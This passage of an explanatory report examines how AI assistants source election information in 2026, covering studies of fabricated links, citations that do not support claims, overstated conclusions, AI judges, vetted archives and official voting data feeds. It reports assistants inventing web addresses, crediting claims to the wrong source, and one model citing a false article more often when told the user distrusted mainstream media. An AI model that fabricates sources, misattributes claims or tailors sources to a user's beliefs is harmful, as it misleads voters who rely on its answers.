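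A count by type of website can't show whether a page was current or applied to the right election. Arizona's permanent statute, on a government site, gave the wrong deadline for 2026. A non-profit's page updated last week could be more useful. The ISD result therefore means that a government address is a poor measure of source quality, not that source quality is unimportant.

Another experiment, Hagar's (2026) *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how six models choose between good and bad pages. Each model got five questions about the 2026 midterms. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, one of which promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models could open any of the ten. Hagar recorded which articles the models cited, but a citation does not show that a model relied on an article, because it may cite a false one to reject it.

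Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 24% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 6%. The three OpenAI models never cited it. Part of the difference is that the Claude models cited more articles overall, averaging 6.4–7.3 of the ten per answer, compared with 2.6–3.1 for OpenAI's. If the models had picked articles at random, the Claude models would have cited the false one in 64–73% of answers and OpenAI's in 26–31%. All six therefore cited it less often than random selection would have, though each model's rate comes from only 50 answers.

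Information about the user could weaken this filtering, so two people who asked the same assistant about the same race could get different sources. Hagar repeated the questions with a stored note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. Opus 5.5 then cited the false article in 54% of its answers. The OpenAI models still never cited it, and the changes for the other two Claude models were too small to be reliable.

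### Local topics that these tests leave out

The encouraging results all come from topics with plenty of good web pages. ISD asked about state voting rules, which election offices publish and non-profits explain. NPR used international stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. In Hagar's experiment, the questions were about national politics or a US Senate candidate, and the false article was one of ten.

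These tests did not cover county council or school board candidates, local ballot measures, or recently moved polling places. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to emerging, very local or little-noticed claims. Even in their test, only Grok rejected a misleading claim about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina.

NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few. The closest evidence for local elections is the *Post*'s test, in which the assistants picked up errors from small, machine-written sites. Removing those sites would not be enough because, as Golebiewski and boyd point out, new bad pages can take their place unless someone publishes good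 ones.

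## Whether the citations exist and support the answer

Citations are supposed to let a voter check an answer. In tests published in 2026, most of the links assistants gave worked, but the pages often did not support everything the assistants had written.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A fabricated citation points to a source that does not exist. An assistant might link to a page named "district-4-candidates-2026" on Alder County's website because the address resembles others on the site, even though the county never created that page. A voter who clicks the link gets an error message.

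Misattribution means crediting a claim to a real source that did not make it. Suppose candidate Ruiz's website says the teachers' union backs Ruiz. If an assistant writes "according to the county clerk, the teachers' union backs Ruiz", it makes the candidate's claim look official. Meta AI made this kind of mistake in NPR's test when it credited a false story to *Le Point*.

An unsupported citation leads to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. For example, an assistant might write that Ruiz is a retired teacher and link to the clerk's list, which contains only names. The claim may be true, but the voter can't confirm it from that page.

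An assistant can also answer from memory and then look for a page to cite. It may have learned in training that polls in Alder County close at 8 p.m., write that, and link to the county's election page. Nothing looks wrong if the page gives the same time, but if the county now closes its polls at 7 p.m., the assistant may keep the old time and cite a page that contradicts it.

It is hard to tell from a finished answer whether the model wrote it from memory. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. That does not prove it was writing from memory, because search results usually include excerpts, which can be enough to support a sentence.

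Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the text. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) point to a 2025 comparison of this approach with citing during writing. The comparison found a trade-off between how many statements had citations and how often the citations were correct.

### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

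citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

Suppose an assistant gives the Alder County voter this four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt, Hale, Okafor and Ruiz are standing in District 4. | Clerk's list, 2022 results | Yes | 1 of 2 |
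| Hale also ran in 2022 and had joined this year's race by January. | 2022 results, January article | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Ruiz is a retired teacher. | Clerk's list | No | 0 of 1 |
| Postal ballots must arrive by election day. | None | No | None to count |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations contribute, so precision is 60%. The second sentence needs both of its pages, because neither page covers all of it.

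The assistant could raise its scores by leaving out the last two sentences. Recall would then be 100% and precision 75%, but the voter would not learn the deadline for postal ballots. Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. An answer that copied the outdated list from the January article and cited it would score 100% on both.

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford had people use these measures to score four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. A benchmark called ALCE automated the scoring the same year. On one of its sets of questions, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time. Those models are now long out of date, but researchers still use similar measures.

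### How AI judges score support

Checking thousands of citations by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it. A program splits an answer into statements, matches each one with its links and downloads the linked pages. A second model, the judge, then checks whether each page supports the statement that cites it.

AttributionBench, a 2024 collection of examples, tests how well judges can tell whether a source supports a statement. According to Onweller and colleagues, even GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%. Macro-F1 averages a judge's performance on supported and unsupported statements, and guessing gives about 50% if there are equal numbers of both.

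Mistakes by a judge can distort comparisons between assistants. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of supported statements and 80% of unsupported ones. If s is the true share of supported statements, the judge will report:

measured support = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

An assistant with a true share of 90% would score 74%, and one with 70% would score 62%. The judge understates both shares and shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 12. It would overstate a true share below 50%.

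Current judges are probably better than GPT-3.5, but how much better is hard to measure. Onweller and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared fact-checking models on 14 benchmarks and found that ambiguous labels substantially changed their rankings. People can also disagree about whether a page supports a claim, such as whether a report that Ruiz filed on Monday supports "Ruiz is on the ballot". Judges can also favour longer answers or text from their own model.

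A citation that was correct when the assistant gave it can also look unsupported if the page changes before the judge downloads it, for example because a candidate withdrew and the clerk updated the list.

### Links to pages that don't exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 23,269 links from answers that ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems gave to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. The systems used models from 2024 and 2025.

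When a link failed, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had gone offline; otherwise, they counted the link as fabricated. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links failed, and 3–13% were fabricated by this definition.

Deep research products, which run many searches and write long reports, fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode accounts for the whole gap. It fabricated 13.3% of its links and supplied almost three quarters of the links from deep research products. OpenAI's deep research product fabricated 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search.

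The archive had no copy of any dead link from four OpenAI models with ordinary search. The models may have written those addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results, though each model supplied only 296–402 links. More than half of the dead links from the two Claude models led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that those links came from an out-of-date search index.

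Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but their method also counts a real page as fabricated if it has gone offline and the archive never saved it. That could easily happen with a candidate list on a small county's website.

The researchers also tested three models on questions from 32 academic and professional fields. About 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links failed, compared with 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gemini gave about 11 links per question, while GPT-5.1 gave 46 and Claude 28. Failure rates ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

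Assistants can remove most dead links by checking each link before showing the answer. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that tests an address and looks it up in the archive. On 435 of the questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The final figures may be slightly too low, because the paper reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's remaining links were fabricated.

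The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. A check of 600 such links in an ordinary browser suggested that 89% led to real pages. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, used the tool but kept generating addresses that it had flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links were dead. A link checker also can't determine whether a page supports the answer, so it would accept a working link to the 2022 results.

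References without a web address are harder to check. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected academic references with false titles, authors or publication details. A checker from the company GPTZero caught 72% of the 467 false references they found in real papers and records, and 72% of the 2,500 they created. A voter would face a similar problem if an assistant cited a local newspaper article only by its headline, especially if the newspaper had no online archive.

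### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues, a team at the accounting firm PwC, tested whether links worked, whether the pages were on the right topic and whether they supported the claims. They had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. One AI judge checked the topic and another checked the facts. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Link worked | Page on the right topic | Page supported the claim |
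|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across all 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but only 39–77% of citations supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 23 points below the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5 Mini gave the most citations and had the lowest support rate of the commercial models.

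Strict scoring explains some of these low figures. The judge compared a sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail twice. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant for only the last one. The judge also failed any citation it was uncertain about.

The four-sentence answer about Alder County would probably score 20% under these rules, because only one of its five citations, the clerk's list in the first sentence, supports a whole sentence by itself. The same answer has a recall of 50% and a precision of 60%, so support rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

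The results may also cover fewer questions than the paper suggests. It mentions 130 questions, but the percentages that each model answered with valid citations, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, fit a total of 30 better.

To test whether more searching helps, the researchers varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. As the limit rose, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and led to pages on the right topic.

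Onweller and colleagues think that models confuse facts from different pages when they read too many. Models may also have combined more sources in each sentence after searching more, which the scoring would penalise. The results with few searches are more relevant to a voter's question about a single race, because an assistant rarely needs dozens of searches to answer it.

### Conclusions that go beyond the evidence

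A sentence can claim too much even when its citations support part of it. If one local poll shows Hale ahead and another shows a tie, an assistant that cites both and writes "Hale is leading the race" overstates the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing.

They took the main conclusions from reports by seven AI systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the pages cited in the report, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then compared the conclusion with all the evidence and gave it a score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no smoothing. The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as materially overstated. The table gives the lowest and highest shares across four sets of research questions:

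| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–68% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Most of these conclusions had some basis. For the four GPT and Claude models, at most about 1% received the worst score. The models usually erred by leaving out a condition or presenting mixed evidence as settled.

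The researchers think models overstate more when they read less of the pages they cite. But Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages and was still one of the two systems that overstated least, so other differences between systems must matter more. Systems that cited more documents also tended to overstate more, but within a single system, reports with more documents were hardly any worse.

These questions required long reports that combined many documents. A list of candidates leaves less room for overstatement than an answer to "Is Okafor popular in District 4?", for which the only evidence might be a few newspaper quotes.

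### Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews

*The New York Times* asked the AI company Oumi to test the summaries Google displays above its search results. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after it switched to Gemini 3.

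Support for the answers got worse over the same period. In Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the share of summaries that gave a correct answer without links that fully supported it rose from 37% to 56%. These are shares of all 158 summaries that Oumi compared between the two rounds, including those with wrong answers. The Decoder reports the same figures as shares of the correct answers only, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

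These rates measure how often sources fail to fully support an answer or claim, not how often it is wrong. In the *Times* text in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, the answers counted as unsupported were all correct, but the linked websites "did not completely support the information they provided". Webb calls unsupported claims hallucinations, which makes them sound false, but many may be true.

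Oumi's program searched Google for each question, took a screenshot of the summary and downloaded the passages it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether the answer was correct, then used its own model, HallOumi++, to check every claim in the summary. A summary failed this check if any claim was unsupported.

In the full test of Gemini 3, Oumi could analyse 1,609 summaries. About 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. A higher share of individual claims, 67%, were supported. The summaries averaged about three claims each, and if each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, all three would be supported only about 30% of the time.

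Longer summaries are therefore more likely to fail, which could explain some of the increase from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Webb gives the number of claims only for Gemini 3, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Oumi also assumed that Google's model received only the cited passage, the page title and the web address. The model may have used other parts of the page, and a reader who clicks the link can see all of it. Those other parts may support some of the claims that Oumi counted as unsupported.

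Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers a smaller version of the test whose answers it has checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by only about 3%. That suggests the mistakes don't matter much, but it doesn't show that the questions are typical of what people search for. The Decoder notes that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong.

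Using HallOumi++ as the judge creates a conflict of interest, because Oumi sells tools for building such models. Oumi checked the judge by hand on 25 correct summaries and reported no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Twenty-five summaries are too few to measure the judge's error rate precisely.

Some of the errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, though it had found the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. A reader could catch either mistake by reading the linked page.

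### Tests by journalists and the Brennan Center

In March 2025, the Tow Center published a test of whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a quotation. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

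The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained fabricated or broken links. The tools also often credited the wrong publisher or linked to a copy of the article on another site.

Licensing deals with publishers did not prevent these mistakes. A deal allows an assistant to use an article but does not ensure that its search will find it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), apparently referring to the same test, reports that ChatGPT Search failed completely 57% of the time on a collection that included articles from OpenAI's partners.

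The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst, at 76%, largely because of its poor sourcing.

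Because journalists scored the answers, the study avoids the problems of AI judges. But its sourcing figure combines answers that gave no source with those that cited the wrong one, so it does not measure misattribution alone. This study and the Tow Center's both tested models that companies have since replaced.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, studied whether chatbots can recognise fake images and recordings. It published a brief on AI and election disinformation in August 2026, and Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote it, discussed it in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results of tests that Abdiaziz Ahmed and his colleagues ran between February and August.

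The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Citations are of limited help in identifying such media. If a voter uploads a picture of a damaged ballot box in Alder County, a link to an accurate page about ballot security does not show whether the picture is real.

### Which failures have become rarer

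Fabricated and broken links seem to have become rarer. They appeared in more than half of the answers from two of the tools the Tow Center tested in early 2025. In the later test by Onweller and colleagues, at most 6% of the links from newer commercial models failed. The improvement may be smaller than the difference between these figures, because the Tow Center asked for the address of one particular article, while the models in the later test could cite any page.

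Citations still often fail to support the claims they accompany. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported about half of statements. In 2026, Oumi found support for two thirds of the claims in Google's summaries, and Onweller and colleagues found that 39–77% of commercial models' citations supported the claim. These measures differ too much to show a trend. Overstatement also remains common in recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

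There is too little evidence to tell whether misattribution has become rarer, or whether assistants now less often add citations to answers they wrote from memory. Measuring the latter would require records of what a model read before it wrote each sentence, which companies rarely share. The final links can also be hard to check. In the BBC news test, Gemini's citations were redirect addresses that worked when clicked, but the researchers' software could not identify the pages they led to.

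Automatic checks can easily catch dead links, and a voter who clicks one notices the problem at once. But the voter has to read the cited page to notice that it doesn't support a claim, and that page could be a long table of candidates for every district in the county.

### Whether more citations mean better answers

Forum AI, the company that tested four chatbots on news topics, went further. In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), it says that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Two other tests found no clear link in either direction. One was the ISD test of voting questions. The other was the BBC news test, in which Suzgun and colleagues compared how often six models cited a source with how often they were right:

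| Model | Answers with at least one link | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both columns put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed:

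correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. GPT-5, for example, ranks second for citations and fifth for accuracy, a difference of 3. The squared differences for all six models add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/210, or about 0.31. If the citation and accuracy rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur 54% of the time.

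Answers in Hindi were both less accurate and less likely to include a link (86%, compared with roughly 94% in English, French and Turkish). Suzgun and colleagues suggest that when a search finds too few relevant pages, an assistant has less to cite and is more likely to be wrong.

Across models, however, the citation rate did not predict accuracy. With only six models, the correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test can't rule out a moderate link.

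## Vetted sources, official data and declining to answer

Readers who check citations catch errors only after an assistant has made them. Developers can prevent some errors by limiting the assistant to vetted pages or official data, or by having it decline when the evidence is weak, but some voters then get no answer.

### An Icelandic test of vetted and open sources

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. The University of Iceland was preparing to relaunch Evrópuvefurinn, a state-funded but editorially independent website that answers the public's questions about the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an AI system to answer those questions, from the website's own archive or from the open web.

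The archive held about 670 relevant articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, around Iceland's previous bid for membership. Nobody had updated them since. The system found the closest articles and gave them to one of Google's Gemini models for the archive answers, while Gemini ran its own searches for the web answers.

The service was not yet public, so no questions from real users were available to test. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 287 questions from material collected by an Icelandic fact-checking project, and the system answered each one in both modes. Five paid reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, judged the answers on seven yes/no criteria. Their 551 evaluations covered 262 archive answers and 187 web answers.

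The table gives the share of evaluations in which an answer met each criterion. The last two columns include only answers that addressed the question.

| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, addressed | Web, addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | | |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Read well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
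| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Web search answers addressed far more of the questions than archive answers did. Reviewers judged both answers to 179 questions. In 82 cases only the web answer addressed the question, and in eight only the archive answer did. Of the archive answers that did not address the question, 87% stated that the website's material was insufficient. Such answers usually fail other criteria too, which lowers the archive's overall scores.

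Among answers that addressed the question, the difference in factual accuracy was not statistically significant, and the archive answers did better on language and readiness for publication. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because the two groups contain different questions, and the archive answers may mainly cover the easier ones.

The archive also ends in 2013, so it can't cover a debate in 2026, and the 48.5% reflects this archive more than vetted collections in general. Adding new articles would probably raise that figure, but people would have to keep writing them.

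### What the reviewers' flags mean

Reviewers also flagged at least one cited source as unfit in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262).

These two rates are not comparable because reviewers could use different flags in each mode. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Editors had already vetted the archive articles, so reviewers could flag those only as outdated, even if they were irrelevant to the question.

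The 35% is still informative by itself. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers most often objected that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or reported second-hand what a primary source would have shown. The flags covered only about 10% of the 1,088 citations in those answers.

Most flags reflect one person's judgement. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to measure how well they agreed. Einarsson and colleagues also acknowledge that experts on the EU may favour it. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance.

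Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as other web answers, and the difference in hallucinations was not significant. But reviewers considered only 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others.

### Asking for good sources and enforcing them

The weak sources appeared even though the web prompt told Gemini to prefer a long list of trusted websites and to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. To measure the list's effect, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer the 287 questions twice more in April 2026, once with the list in its prompt and once without. Listed sites made up 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it.

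The list therefore had some effect, but about four in five citations still went to other sites. Not all of those were poor choices, since the prompt allowed other reputable sources. RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, was not on the list and received 50 citations in each run.

In the main test, by contrast, Gemini never cited RÚV in 287 web answers, even with nearly the same prompt. The runs took place a few days apart, and the researchers collected the citations in a different format. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that an assistant's choice of sources depends on its whole configuration, so results from one setup may not apply to another.

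Developers can also enforce a list of approved sites with a filter like the one in Anthropic's search tool. Pages from other sites never reach the model, so it can't cite them. But a filter makes any mistake in the list more serious. Enforcing this list would have shut out RÚV completely.

Someone also has to decide which sites belong on the trusted list. One reviewer rejected a page as not neutral because the European Movement had published it, yet the list included the website of European Movement Ireland. Einarsson and colleagues warn that a fixed list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. They suggest letting users choose which sites a search may draw on.

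In Alder County, a filter that allowed only the clerk's website would remove the outdated January article and any machine-written voter guides, but not the 2022 results if the clerk hosts them. If the search engine had not indexed the current list, the assistant could not look for it on another site. If a voter asked about Okafor's views on a planned road, the filter would block Okafor's own website.

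The two approaches can also work together. Reviewers noticed that some web answers cited a weaker page when Evrópuvefurinn had a better article, for example on the conditions for adopting the euro. The researchers had left the archive off the trusted list to test the model's other sources. They suggest adding it for the public service so that the model can use a vetted article where one exists and search the web otherwise.

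### Vetted context for political fact-checking

An American study found a much larger benefit from vetted material. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 political claims. The fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models had to predict it.

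The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, they calculated:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each rating and averages those scores over the six ratings. A perfect score is 1.

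Each model judged the claims with and without summaries of PolitiFact articles. In the runs below, the model received the six summaries that best matched each claim.

| Model | No search or summaries | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Web search helped the two OpenAI models a great deal but slightly lowered Gemini's score. Gemini gave a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may have made little use of search. Models built for step-by-step reasoning did little better than comparable standard models. Three of the four scored 0.06 higher on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower. The best reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, scored only 0.38 without search or summaries.

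The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%. That figure is high partly because most models started from very low scores. GPT-4o with web search, which started at 0.76, improved by 21%.

Each summary also ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six in 98% of cases, so a model mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that access to the right information is the main limit on these models, but the test doesn't show whether the models could judge a new claim from good evidence alone.

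This matters less for a list of candidates, because the clerk's list also contains the answer and the assistant only has to find the right row and copy the names. The high scores suggest that even models from 2024 and early 2025 could do this kind of task well. GPT-4o mini did worse with both web search and summaries than with summaries alone, so adding web pages to a vetted source may sometimes hurt. But OpenAI's search versions are separate models and may differ in other ways.

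### Official voting data

Assistants can get vetted answers about voting rules from a data feed. About 10,000 jurisdictions run elections in the United States, and they publish their information in different formats. Staff at Democracy Works, the non-profit that supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, collect this information from election offices, check it and convert it into one format that software can query. According to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026), a product can answer directly from the data, send users to a trusted page such as the organisation's TurboVote site, or do both.

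Anthropic first used a pop-up that offered to take users to TurboVote, under a partnership that Democracy Works (2024) announced in February 2024. Anthropic explained at the time that it did not train its models often enough for them to provide real-time election information. In 2026 it also announced that official, state-specific voting information would appear in Claude.ai conversations, as Schaul and Duncan reported in October.

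OpenAI chose to have ChatGPT answer voting questions directly. Democracy Works (2026) announced its partnership with OpenAI in May, and by 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, ChatGPT was using its data on registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. The answers include links to official sources.

Google has been adding similar data to Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). The data come from state and local governments and Democracy Works.

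With a feed, the assistant doesn't have to find the right page, rank it above an old one or work out which election it covers, all steps at which search can fail. But ChatGPT, Claude and Google's products share a supplier, Democracy Works, so a mistake in its data could appear in all of them at the same time. Democracy Works could also correct the mistake for all of them at once.

The companies' descriptions are mostly about how to vote and much less about who is running. Anthropic said in 2024 that TurboVote had added the names of candidates in federal and state elections, but did not mention local candidates. States United recommends that AI companies connect their products directly to official candidate filing records, which would address the incomplete lists it found.

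No published test compares the same assistant with and without these data. ISD ran its test in June, before OpenAI's feed was live. Errors continued after the partnerships began, both in the *Washington Post*'s test and in a test of seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers on voting logistics given in October in the seven-chatbot test were wrong or outdated.

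Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an audit of VoteMate, an assistant that answers questions about a voter's actual ballot using data from Democracy Works and other vetted sources. For a more direct comparison, the researchers plan to measure VoteMate's accuracy and neutrality against those of leading general models.

### Google's lists of links

Google took a different approach in February 2026, when it replaced many of its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. In private browsing, the summaries had averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links. The new format had nine words of text and an average of 9.6 links. States United's spot checks suggested that Google still showed summaries for questions on other topics on the same days.

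A list of links can't misstate a deadline, but the voter still has to choose the right page. States United did not test whether people found the right answer with either format, or how quickly.

The change was also inconsistent, as summaries came back on some days in February and then disappeared again. When States United asked Google's AI why, the response included improving accuracy, reducing hallucinations and making AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without information about its developer's reasons.

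*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in a quick check that, as of June, ordinary Google search still left out AI text on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode answered. Google search does not leave out AI text everywhere, though. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* describes a study of more than 170,000 automated queries during a Swiss referendum campaign, in which 43% of the Google queries returned an AI overview.

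### Referring voters to official tools

An assistant can send voters to an official lookup tool whether or not it also writes an answer. A link in a fixed banner is more reliable than one the model has to generate each time. In States United's test, ChatGPT mentioned state election sites far more often in answers about polling places than in answers to other questions.

States United says the difference exists because an assistant could not match an address to precinct maps in real time. That may be changing now that OpenAI's data include voting locations. If ChatGPT starts to answer these questions itself, it could save voters a step, but it could also make errors that referrals used to prevent.

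Referrals work only if people follow them. Democracy Works points to research showing that people rarely click source links after reading an AI summary, though the group has an interest in companies using its data for direct answers. In the *Post*'s test, warnings and links to state tools often appeared below hundreds of words of partly wrong information. Jevin West told Schaul and Duncan that such disclaimers have limited effect, but that the separate links ChatGPT and Claude add below many election answers are a step in the right direction.

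### When an assistant should decline

Declining to answer, or abstention, prevents errors but also loses some correct answers. Coverage is the share of questions that an assistant answers, and its error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose 100 voters ask who is running in their districts, and the assistant finds evidence of varying quality:

| Best evidence found | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
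|---|---|---|---|
| Current official list | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| News article only | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Nothing current | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The assistant could follow any of three policies:

| Policy | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 100% | 73 | 27 | 27% |
| Decline when nothing is current | 80% | 69 | 11 | 14% |
| Answer only from an official list | 50% | 48 | 2 | 4% |

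Declining to answer when no source is current avoids 16 wrong answers and loses only four right ones. Also declining when there is only a news article avoids another nine wrong answers but loses 21 right ones. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Let a right answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − c × (1 − p) on average. The assistant should therefore answer when:

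p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. It would then answer from news articles, which are right 70% of the time here. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the threshold rises to 75% and the assistant should decline to answer from them.

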